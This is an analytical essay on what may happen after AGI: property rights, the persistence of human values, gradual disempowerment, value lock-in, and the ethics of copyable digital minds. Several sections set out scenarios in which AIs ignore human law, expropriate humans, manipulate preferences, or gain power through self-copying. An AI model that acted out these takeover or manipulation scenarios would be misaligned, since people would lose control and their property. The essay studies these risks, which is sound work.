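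Thompson describes two ways property could fail. Powerful AI systems might ignore human law, which would make a share certificate worthless to rich and poor alike. Or people might stay in charge and rewrite the law, as they would have good reason to do if a few families owned almost everything. Trammell and Patel recommend something close to this second possibility. Mowshowitz calls heavy wealth taxes the "nice" case of not respecting property, but owners can live with a tax that follows known rules, as they do now, so the first possibility is the serious objection.

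Trammell and Patel briefly discuss enforcement, and accept that an elite with an obedient robot army could put down a revolution without popular support. But they argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They think that, with some imagination, a society could leave ordinary people enough power to demand a say in its laws. This reply is weak, because it works only if weapons spread faster than defences, and a world in which many people can start a plague has worse problems than inequality. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit that humans' share of useful military power would go to zero along with their share of capital.

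Even with cooperative machines and honest courts, it isn't clear what owning a galaxy would mean. Patel introduced the essay by saying that the descendants of today's most patient AI investors would probably control all the galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, too far for an owner or a tax authority on Earth to supervise. Owning something that far away would mean little more than having sent out machines that keep following their original instructions.

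### What economists leave unsaid

Kulveit generalized the complaint in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). An economic model reduces the world to a few numbers and equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Economists learned what they can safely leave out by studying human economies, and some of their assumptions are so basic that nobody states them. At least four of these unstated assumptions affect property.

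One assumption behind our ideas of property and money is that all consumers are human. Firms seek profit, but the profit goes to people, who spend it on things they want. An AI with its own capital and aims would also spend money, and none of it would have to reach a person. This could happen without any rebellion. Kulveit imagines a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science. It keeps the patents, reinvests the income, and has no human trustees because they would be less reliable. The foundation does what its founder wanted, but no human receives its income or has any influence over it.

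Trammell and Patel's own reasoning makes such a foundation more important than they recognise. They expect charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, since patient savers eventually accumulate the most wealth. An AI-run fund that never dies, never overspends and has no heirs would be more patient than any family. Their fourth premise therefore suggests that, unless the law prevented it, wealth would still become concentrated, but funds of this kind would eventually own nearly all of it instead of people.

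Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares humans dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old girl and her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by manipulating her, but also by explaining consequences or showing her something new. The law protects children partly for this reason, and courts generally won't hold a small child to a contract. If AI could influence adults as easily, courts would have to be equally suspicious of an adult's sale or gift. Someone could lose a fortune by agreeing to give it away, without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to shield human minds from some kinds of influence. A reader replied that liberal societies already do this in some cases, such as addictive products, and are still liberal. That is fair, but the legislators writing the new protections would also need protection from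 AI influence.

A third assumption is that somebody enforces property rights. Kulveit points out that ownership is often just a row in a database that a state or company runs. The row counts because the state can detect violations, has the force to stop them, and is willing to use it. AI would probably improve detection and force, but it is less certain that states would stay willing to use them to protect property. The writer Rudolf Laine argues that since the industrial revolution states have had selfish reasons to treat their people well, because a strong state needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. It also had to worry about strikes and mutinies. A state whose economy and army ran on AI would have much less to fear from its citizens. It would lose little if it stopped protecting their property, though it might continue out of principle. Laine sees democracy as the best hope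 of that.

The last assumption is that we can count the agents in a market. An AI system might copy itself, split or merge with another. If one borrows a million dollars and then makes a copy with all its skills, it is unclear whether the copy owes anything. It is also unclear whether a thousand copies bidding at an auction count as a thousand bidders or one. Registries and insolvency courts already keep track of companies that merge, split and own one another, but an AI system might copy itself a thousand times in an afternoon, much faster than any company splits.

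A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked for examples of conclusions that fail once we drop these assumptions. The commenter said that models predicting explosive growth or a falling labour share don't seem to depend on whether AIs consume things or influence human preferences. This is largely right, because forecasts of how much machines will produce still hold under most of the failures that Kulveit lists. But forecasts of who will receive that output, which matter for property, are much more likely to be wrong.

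### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Kulveit offers a calculation to show how quickly the doubts add up. A "crucial consideration" is one that could reverse a result. Suppose an analysis takes the usual view on ten of these without examining them, and each time there is a 60% chance that the usual view is right. The chance that it is right every time is:

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

The analysis therefore holds in about 0.6% of cases, so he thinks it has basically no practical relevance. In the comments he put the chance that Trammell and Patel's central assumptions in particular would hold at roughly one in a hundred if things go on as they are.

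The calculation treats the ten assumptions as independent, like ten tosses of a coin. Those about property plainly aren't. If humans keep control of AI, they probably also keep their courts, their capital and their power to tax, and if they lose control, they probably lose all of these. Suppose there is an even chance of an orderly transition. In an orderly one each assumption has a 95% chance of being true, and otherwise it has a 25% chance. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten are true is now about 30%:

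$$0.5 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.25^{10} \approx 0.30$$

If the assumptions always held or failed together, the chance that they all hold would be 60%. Dependence between them can also lower that chance. Kulveit mentions economists who treat AI as capital that anyone can replicate, but still rely on comparative advantage to keep human labour relevant, which it does only while copies of the AI are scarce. When assumptions conflict like this, the chance that they all hold may be close to zero.

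The calculation also assumes that any single error would overturn the conclusion, which isn't always true. If each wrong assumption had an even chance of overturning it, the conclusion would survive each of the ten 80% of the time, and the probability that it survives all ten would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Trammell and Patel's conclusion doesn't depend on all of their premises. Even if they are wrong that the rich will get better returns, for example, fortunes would still diverge because some people save more. But if they are wrong that humans will own the capital, the conclusion fails as a claim about people.

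These corrections greatly raise Kulveit's figure, but they don't make the essay a good forecast. The 60% is also only an illustration, and giving each assumption 90% would raise the original result to 35%. A low figure doesn't support any particular alternative either. The other 99.4% includes human extinction, a worldwide welfare state and everything in between, and anyone who predicts one of these in detail also relies on a long chain of assumptions.

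### What a conditional model is for

Trammell and Patel say they want to explore what follows if growth comes to depend on capital alone, and that they make no claim about when AGI will arrive. A conditional claim can be worth knowing even when its condition is unlikely, which is why engineers work out what happens if both pumps in a system fail.

Imas defended this kind of work when he and Trammell talked to Patel in June 2026. He thinks economists' individual forecasts have been famously bad. He would rather start with an outcome, such as a labour share of zero, and ask what would have to be scarce to produce it, because researchers then know which data to collect. He also admitted that "we don't have any political economy in any of our models", which is Kulveit's complaint too.

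Other economists answered Trammell and Patel within the terms of their model. Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) considers separately the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to contain inequality. A person can accept the first and reject the second without any view about galaxies. Albrecht said elsewhere that he had no good intuition for what would happen across galaxies in a thousand years, so building from the basics seemed reasonable to him. Mowshowitz replied that even "wealth" and "consumption" might not mean anything similar by then.

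Kulveit doesn't object to narrow models if their authors say clearly where they apply, but he does object to presenting them as pictures of the future. *Capital in the 22nd Century* does some of both. Its introduction is careful to make the argument conditional, but its subtitle says that Piketty is "probably right about the future", and it later gives investment advice to readers who want their heirs to own a fair slice of that future. That advice depends on how likely the condition is, as well as on what would follow from it.

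### Whether capital would matter more

Laine argues that money would matter more than ever after AGI, contrary to the common view that it would stop mattering. At present, he says, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year Blue Origin began. The company started two years before SpaceX and was better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Rich people often can't recognise talent, talent is scarce, and the most talented people tend to care about things other than pay. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough chips could run a copy of the best researcher. The rich could then buy results directly, while people without money would lose their main bargaining power, which is their work. Laine fears a static society in which status depends on family connections, such as having an uncle who once worked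 at OpenAI.

He allows one exception to the claim that money would survive. If a single AI system planned the whole economy, it might not need prices. Otherwise, goods would still be finite, however abundant, and separate agents who trade would need some way to set terms. Some form of money is therefore a reasonable prediction for any world with several independent powers, though humans might not have much of it.

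Laine counts factories and data centres as capital, along with the money that pays for them, and he complains that many readers take him to mean only money. If the law failed, a data centre would still be enormously valuable and would give power to whoever physically controlled it, but a pension fund's shares in it might be worth nothing. So Laine's view of capital can be right even if Yudkowsky is right about title deeds.

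### Giving AIs something to lose

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that powerful AIs might uphold property law themselves. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes letting AIs own things once they have goals that persist from one situation to the next. They could earn wages, refuse tasks, sign contracts and hold land or shares. Humans might do no useful work and live on their investments. Assadi thinks the AIs wouldn't rob them, because that would put everyone's property in doubt, including the AIs' own.

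Assadi uses Alaska to illustrate the reasoning. The state's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he applies this to a world with weak, middling and strong AIs. If the strong AIs robbed humans for being useless, the weak ones would see that the same could happen to them once newer models made them useless, and they might refuse to keep working for the same pay.

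The proposal would also give companies a reason to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend. A company whose AI can demand wages recovers its costs only if the AI wants to pay it back.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had already made a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under current law humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, even though both would lose heavily in the conflict. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could build up a record of small trades that benefit both. Unlike Assadi's version, this proposal requires AIs to want something that humans produce.

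Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, raised several objections. The AIs might draw a line between those who still do something useful and those who don't. Conquest would also tempt them more than it tempts humans, because the winners could run copies of themselves on the losers' computers. And people mostly still eat pigs, although by Assadi's reasoning they should want to set a better example for later AIs. Assadi answered that every AI will expect to become useless eventually, that AIs under threat could wreck their own computers first, and that pigs, unlike humans, can't understand or keep a bargain. He thinks that ability would be enough, just as Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach even though he doesn't understand how the company works.

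Assadi's example is weaker than it looks because Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to courts that neither of them controls. Assadi needs a case in which Amazon also enforces the law.

Mowshowitz worries instead that if AIs are allowed to own capital and are the best investors, they will end up with nearly all of it even if nobody's rights are ever violated. When a LessWrong reader raised this, Salib and Goldstein's side replied that a key question is whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. Humans could still grow richer in absolute terms while their share shrank. But they would be a powerless minority with attractive assets, and Mowshowitz notes that stronger groups have often robbed such minorities while respecting one another's property.

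Assadi accepts that his argument would fail in some cases. A single AI that got far ahead of everyone else would have nobody to reassure, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property law. He puts the chance at 5–10% of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without more chips.

### When power changed hands

Much of Assadi's evidence comes from history. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned grain and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. A world war and a civil war account for some of this, but Lenin recognised that the policies had contributed. He allowed private trade again but didn't give the landowners their estates back. A society can find that it needs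 property rights without needing the previous owners, and AIs might likewise want secure property among themselves but see no reason to extend those rights to us.

Seizing one group's property does not always make others fear that they will be next. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, and many lay landowners bought it. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let them keep it. The monks were a clearly separate group, so robbing them threatened few others, and the sales gave many powerful families a reason to defend the seizure.

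The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the federal government and had taken up settled farming, as Jefferson had wanted. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The army removed them anyway in 1838, and Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery. Assadi regards the removal as a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were costlier. He may be right, but even so, the Cherokee suffered more from that mistake than the United States did.

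Owners have sometimes kept much of their property under a stronger power. Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and that even the Mongols and the conquistadors didn't take everything. These conquerors usually needed local people to farm, pay taxes and keep order, but AIs would not need people for this.

Japan's samurai are closer to the humans in Assadi's picture. They lived on hereditary stipends, and after 1873 a conscript army made them unnecessary as warriors. In 1876 the government forced them to exchange the stipends for bonds that paid less, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. The state still formally kept its promises, but they were worth much less. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them. Many samurai found new careers as officials, teachers or policemen, an option humans might not have after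 AGI.

The worst case Assadi discusses is Tasmania, where nineteenth-century settlers took everything and killed or removed the whole population. The two sides had no law in common, and the settlers found no authority they could negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. Humans would be safer if many kinds of AI joined existing firms and markets one at a time, and came to depend on the same contracts and courts as everyone else. His historical cases can't show how long that dependence would last once AIs were running the courts.

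## Whether human values would persist and shape the outcome

Many people who expect continuity after AGI base that expectation more on human nature than on property law. They think the future will reflect what people care about because people will still care about it. This argument combines three claims: people will keep roughly the values they have, those values will still steer events, and the result will be good by those values. Each can be true without the others. When Henry VIII closed the monasteries, the monks kept their faith but lost their influence. Commuters hate traffic jams but cause them by driving at the same time, so human choices can produce an outcome nobody wanted. A kind superintelligence might also give people a world they love without giving them a say in it.

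### Two optimistic forecasts

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) argues that much of what people value will persist. He expects what people can do in the 2030s to differ wildly from any earlier time, but thinks they will still love their families, make things, play games and swim in lakes. He notes that people quickly got used to chatbots, and he expects later wonders to become routine too. He also argues that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were games, though the people who do them find them important. He thinks humans are built to care about what other humans think and do, and not much about machines, so they will go on making things for one another.

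These reasons give little evidence that people would influence the outcome, since people who can adapt to almost anything can also adapt to having no say. Altman himself describes social media feeds as misaligned AI, because they exploit a user's short-term wants at the expense of her long-term ones. The feed fails to serve the user's values even though those values haven't changed. Altman therefore says a good outcome depends on solving alignment and then making superintelligence widely available. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply, objects that he is trying to reassure readers when things will go badly by default.

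*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, describes the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. Amodei thinks people would still find life meaningful, because meaning comes mostly from relationships and most people already aren't the best in the world at anything. He also thinks some human values have an advantage over others because they build on one another. It is easy to agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and then that this applies to everyone's children. Most people want attackers punished, and it isn't much harder to accept that punishment should be consistent. In his view, intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy accumulate in this way and lead towards democracy and the rule of law, while destructive impulses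 mostly don't accumulate. AI would therefore speed up changes that humanity had already begun.

Amodei calls this a statistical tendency, and other parts of his essay show how weak it might be. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace, since it would also help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, and he says the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely. The two positions are compatible if good values can win arguments but need power to prevail in other conflicts. The same problem arises in an economy he mentions as a possibility, where AI systems would distribute resources to humans based on the AIs' own judgement of what to reward, which would ultimately derive from human values. People's influence would then depend on how accurately the AIs had learned those values. The essay describes what happens if everything goes right, and in January 2026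 Amodei published a sequel about the risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong, though he remains optimistic.

### Leaving one thing out

Yudkowsky thinks it might not be enough for an AI to learn human values almost correctly. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

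Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that cares about everything except conscious experience might fill the universe with genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would matter most.

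Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily dislike repetition, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Someone with a thousand dinners left in a town should try plenty of restaurants and then, if only the food matters, eat at the best one every night. Most people would still want variety, because evolution gave them a taste for novelty itself, but a mind without that taste wouldn't see repetition as a problem to fix.

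The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. If the worth of a future is the average of ten parts, each scored from zero to one, leaving out one part lowers it by at most 0.1, but if it is their product, leaving out any part reduces it to zero. Yudkowsky thinks at least some parts combine as in a product. This is convincing for consciousness, since friendship and discovery hardly seem to matter if nobody experiences them. It is less convincing for boredom, because someone who values only pleasure would say the billionth repetition of a pleasant experience is as good as the first.

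Fragility also depends on how power is distributed. People with different values can share a city without ruining one another's lives, partly because none of them can rebuild it to suit themselves. The argument is strongest when one agent or a united group can shape the whole future around its own values. Current methods of building AI also make some omissions less likely. Developers don't have to remember to specify boredom, for example, because language models learn from human writing that people dislike repetition. But a system can predict what people want without aiming to provide it, as a con artist does with his victims.

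Yudkowsky accepts that almost everything on the surface may change. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods he can't imagine, but he thinks such a galaxy won't appear unless someone who already values it works to create it. He therefore thinks our deepest values must persist, and that nothing guarantees they will.

### Hanson's descendants

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson (2023) argues that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future in general. He assumes that human culture is very flexible, that over the last 100,000 years it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that these will soon change more than fifty times faster. If so, our descendants will have values very different from ours, even if all of them are human. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring a thousand years of cultural change, and many people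 alive today would have to live with the results.

He compares this with a scenario where a single AI rapidly improves itself and conquers the world. In that scenario our successors are machines, which he doubts matters, and the change happens faster than he finds plausible. He concedes that a single AI would also be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

Hanson also expects AIs to be less alien than other people fear. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) argues that companies and their customers will in effect choose the values of AIs, and that they will test AIs in unusual situations because most mistakes harm them. It adds that AIs will have to fit into jobs designed for humans. Hanson accepts that AIs could still become richer than people without any violence, and that humans might then live comfortably without being at the centre of civilisation. He notes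 that many critics would reject this outcome even if the AIs earned their position under the rules we apply to one another.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson goes further and says AIs are literally our descendants, because they inherit our culture and evolutionary theory in its general form applies to anything that causes similar things to exist later. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks we should indulge AIs. Several readers replied that people love particular children, or care about beings with humanlike experience, and don't value descendants in this technical sense. They are right that a definition can't settle what anyone should care about.

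### Drift and replacement

Hanson's weakest assumption is probably that culture keeps pace with the economy. If human values change mainly as new generations grow up, they might change slowly even during very rapid economic growth. But AI companies can replace their models several times a year, so the values of AIs could change about as fast as Hanson expects.

It is also unclear how far human values have already drifted. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases two conversations about this. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that people have kept core values such as happiness but changed their minds about how to achieve them. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would see a lot of good in our world once the shock wore off. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that had the values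 of China in 2000 BC. Hanson replied with a list of things that would upset the ancients, including our neglect of the gods, our disrespect for elders and our emphasis on romance.

Hanson's best point in these conversations is that a value can be described at different levels of abstraction, and he sees no principle for choosing among them. Someone who loves a song may not mind losing it if people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still like music, or even losing music if they enjoy something else that is difficult and expressive. This is a problem for the claim that core values persist, because almost any value persists if it is described abstractly enough. But the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make every change equally acceptable, since losing everyone who can hear is worse than losing a song.

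In ordinary drift, the people who hold the new values grew up among people who held the old ones, and could argue with them. They also have to live in the society they create. They all need food, fall ill and want company, which limits how strange their values can become. Decision-makers can be replaced without these checks. Within about twenty years of the Norman Conquest in 1066, the newcomers held nearly all the great estates in England and made the decisions, though the English hadn't changed their minds. But the Normans were still human and needed the peasants. AI decision-makers might not need anyone or share the needs that every human has. So ordinary drift is at most a partial precedent for handing decisions to AI.

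Hanson can answer that our culture shapes AIs too, since companies train them on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from saying that AIs will fit into the human economy to saying that they will have values like ours. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws protecting humans will still bind AIs that hold most of the hard power.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's argument about human descendants more interesting. If our descendants would create a world that we would find worthless after full reflection, even without AI, that seems to Carlsmith like a reason to influence their values more, rather than to worry less about AI. People often defend changes in values by saying they are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't stop later values from developing. But almost any being is glad of the process that produced it, even one that wants to maximise suffering.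 A more useful question is whether the Greeks would be glad. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence of change, because he thinks reasoned argument has had little to do with how values have changed. Carlsmith shares Hanson's discomfort with trying to control the values of people who don't exist yet.

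### Why institutions serve people

Human influence could also shrink without a conquest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. Firms need workers and have to pay them, and the workers spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or refuse to shoot. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so a culture that ruined its followers would tend to die out.

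AI could replace people in all these roles. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals. Losing influence in one area would cause people to lose it in others. Firms with few human workers could spend their profits on lobbying, states that depended on those firms for revenue would have reason to agree with them, and AIs could write most of what people read about the policies in question. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humans permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

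For example, suppose a city and a data centre need the same water. The government protects the residents' supply while they pay most of the taxes. Years later, the data centre pays 95% of the taxes, which also fund the residents' incomes. The residents can still vote, but they may vote to give up the water because they can't afford to lose the data centre. Nobody has broken a law or deceived them, but they will be in a weaker position in the next dispute.

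Every AI in this example could be doing exactly what its owner wants, so aligning each system with its owner wouldn't prevent the outcome. Divisions among the AIs wouldn't prevent it either, because gradual disempowerment doesn't require them to coordinate, and competition among them and their owners would be enough. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that AIs won't unite against humans, any more than clever people unite against everyone else. That is a good reason to doubt a coordinated takeover, but not gradual disempowerment.

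States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence of how governments behave when they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which built its democratic institutions long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, has remained a democracy. Voting and habit can evidently keep a government responsive when it could raise money in other ways. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, officials and soldiers, so its example can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people at all.

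*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This could be wrong, because data centres and chip factories depend on a working society, and mass unemployment or political breakdown might stop companies from building more of them. People would then keep more influence, but in a much poorer and more dangerous world.

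### A narrow target

Even if people stay in charge, they may not create anything close to the best future they could. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, compares two ways of improving the long-term future. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction. *Flourishing* is how good we should expect the future to be if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates the comparison with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views:

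$$\text{gain from certain survival} = 0.2 \times 0.1 = 2\%$$

$$\text{gain from the best future if we survive} = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$$

On these numbers, perfecting the futures in which we survive would be worth 36 times as much as removing every risk to survival. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing those risks. But Flourishing may be much harder to improve, so MacAskill doesn't conclude that it should come first.

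This calculation depends almost entirely on the 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half that value. They compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an uninhabited island, where the crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and near, if they navigate well, or if they can send out smaller boats.

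They think few possible futures would come close to the best one. Many people would call a free, peaceful and abundant world utopian, but it could still be making an enormous moral mistake. Past societies that thought well of themselves kept slaves, and most people today pay for factory farming. Future people could be wrong about what makes a life go well, how many people there should be, how to treat digital minds or what to do with the resources of other galaxies. If value is a product of several such factors, one serious mistake can remove most of it. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from zero to one. The average future then has about 3% of the maximum value, and fewer than one in a thousand has at least half of it. As with Kulveit's ten assumptions, assuming independence makes the result look worse, since a society wise enough to get one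 factor right would probably do well on others.

The size of the target also depends on how value grows with resources. According to some moral views, twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, without limit. On these views, a civilisation that stayed in the solar system would miss out on almost all the value it could have created, and one that settled the galaxies but used them slightly wrongly might do little better. Other views put an upper limit on value, and a single happy planet might come close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the target is small on many of these views too. For example, if a view counts good and bad things separately, a small share of resources spent on something terrible could outweigh goods that had already approached their limit.

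MacAskill accepts that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall far short of what is possible, so the 10% is very different from a forecast that life will be bad. Amodei's world without disease or poverty might be such a future. Someone with a suitable bounded view could agree with every prediction MacAskill makes about that world and still consider it nearly perfect.

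### Whether people would come to agree

Even if few possible futures are very good, people might reach one if they all aimed for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether most people will converge on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it.

There are some reasons for hope. Almost every government now condemns slavery, which was once common across the world. After AGI, people would have more time to reflect and could take advice from systems that reason much better than any philosopher. They would also be rich enough that more luxuries would add little to their lives, so they might spend more of their wealth on moral aims.

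But past agreement may have come from shared circumstances. People who want very different things in the end can all want food, safety and honest officials now. Their disagreements would matter more once technology let each of them get what they ultimately wanted. Amodei's argument about fairness explains why people might agree that every child should have medicine, but it doesn't help them decide whether to fill a galaxy with happy minds or leave it empty.

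Better advice might not help either. People could start from different values and ask their advisers to develop them in different directions. Some might not ask, for fear of changing their minds. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions after reflection. If there are such facts, they might be so far from what people now care about that learning them would motivate hardly anyone. Replying to readers of its newsletter, Forethought confirmed that even if moral realism were true, many or most people might not act on the right views. One reader had objected that different AGIs would give different advice, so factions might use them to strengthen their own worldviews. This fits the argument, which doesn't require a single AI.

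The strongest case for moral convergence is that nobody has yet seen people reflect with as much time, money and help as advanced AI could provide. Past moral disagreements took place in far worse conditions. This is a reason to be uncertain about whether people would agree, but a forecaster who expects agreement needs a further reason.

### Trade and threats

People who never agree can still make deals. Suppose half the world's power belongs to people who want Earth to remain a place of forests and villages, and half to people who want as many happy lives as possible. If they divided everything equally, each side would get half of what it wanted. But the first group cares mostly about Earth, and the second can find far more room elsewhere. If the first group takes Earth and the second takes the distant galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants.

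MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade could bring about a mostly-great future even if only some people aim at the good. Trade works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example, a group with a tenth of the galaxies might want to fill every galaxy with one kind of life, while its rivals want to fill every galaxy with another. The group may then have nothing to offer its rivals and end up with only its tenth.

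Trade also requires someone with power to hold the right view. If one person in a thousand holds it, then eight million people do in a world of eight billion, but a ruling council of ten people chosen at random would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Concentrated power could therefore ruin a future that would have gone well despite wide disagreement.

Threats are another danger. Someone who learns what others care about could threaten to create what they most hate, such as vast numbers of suffering minds, unless they hand over resources. If the victims give in, they have less left for good purposes, and if they refuse, the blackmailer may carry out the threat. In a reply to readers, Forethought says that threats could remain a problem far into the future, even if moral realism is true. A legal system that enforces bargains but also reliably punishes threats would help, but this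 again raises the question of who would run the courts.

### Values that stop changing

All these hopes assume that people will have time to reflect and bargain before anything becomes permanent. Until now, nobody has been able to keep a society's values fixed for very long. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, officials reinterpret founding documents, and rivals invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change.

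A written constitution can't answer questions its authors never considered, but a digital mind that understood and shared their values could. Its owners could store an exact copy, which officials could start up and consult whenever a dispute arose. They could also compare AI officials with the stored version and replace any that had changed. Storage devices fail, but a system can keep several copies and repair each by majority vote. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of a particular error before the next check, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and more copies would make the figure far smaller. With copies in many places, no single disaster could destroy them all.

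The institution would still need protection from outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their conclusion assumes that developers could build AI that faithfully keeps a given set of values. It doesn't imply that the great powers would agree on what to preserve, and a group that seized power wouldn't need their agreement.

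The argument conflicts with Hanson's belief that values will always drift. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Grace that once the first colonists left for another star, civilisation as a whole could no longer decide which changes to allow. That is plausible for human settlers, who would have children and disagree with one another, but less plausible if the ship carries AIs that check one another against the same stored values. Hanson also fears that people might coordinate worldwide to prevent change, so he has reason to worry about the technology even if he doubts that anyone will use it this way.

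If human values were locked in, they could persist and fully shape the future, and the result could still be terrible. If the English government of 1520 had been able to lock in its values, it might still be burning heretics, and its subjects would probably think this normal. Present values may contain errors just as serious. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. But leaving everything open is also risky, because a faction could use that freedom to make its own values permanent. To prevent this, people would need some lasting rules, such as limits on how long any ruler can hold power or any law can stay in force, and would have to agree on them before anyone was powerful enough to ignore them.

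## Whether moral intuitions hold for minds that can be copied, paused or sped up

MacAskill and Moorhouse include the treatment of digital minds among the things future people could get badly wrong. A digital mind runs on computers, so its owner, or the mind itself, could in principle copy, pause or speed it up. People formed their moral judgements among beings who have one body each, live at the same speed and take years to grow up. Some of those judgements would work just as well for digital minds, but others would lead to absurd results.

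### Rules that rest on facts

American lawyers used to hold that whoever owned a piece of land also owned the air above it, all the way up. The rule did no harm while nobody could fly. In the 1940s, military aircraft began passing so low over Thomas Causby's chicken farm in North Carolina that frightened hens flew into the walls and died. In 1946 the Supreme Court dropped the old rule, since it would have made every airliner a trespasser, but still held that the government owed Causby compensation for ruining his farm. The principle that you should pay for destroying someone's livelihood still applied after air travel had made the airspace rule unworkable.

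Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish mid-level principles, which suit particular circumstances, from foundational ones. Their main example is reproduction. Most people accept that couples may decide how many children to have, and that society must provide for children whose parents can't or won't. We can follow both rules because human reproduction is slow. Pregnancy takes nine months, and a child takes fifteen to twenty years to mature and has to learn everything from scratch.

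Copying a mind that runs as a program takes only as long as copying its file, and the copy is an adult from the start. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload, a program that reproduces a particular human brain from a detailed scan, who wants as large a clan as possible. Every copy has the same wish and starts copying itself. If their number doubled every hour, there would be more than 16 million after a day. The clan soon couldn't pay for its electricity and would need welfare. If it kept growing faster than the economy, the welfare money would run out, and either some of the copies would die or somebody would have to stop them from reproducing.

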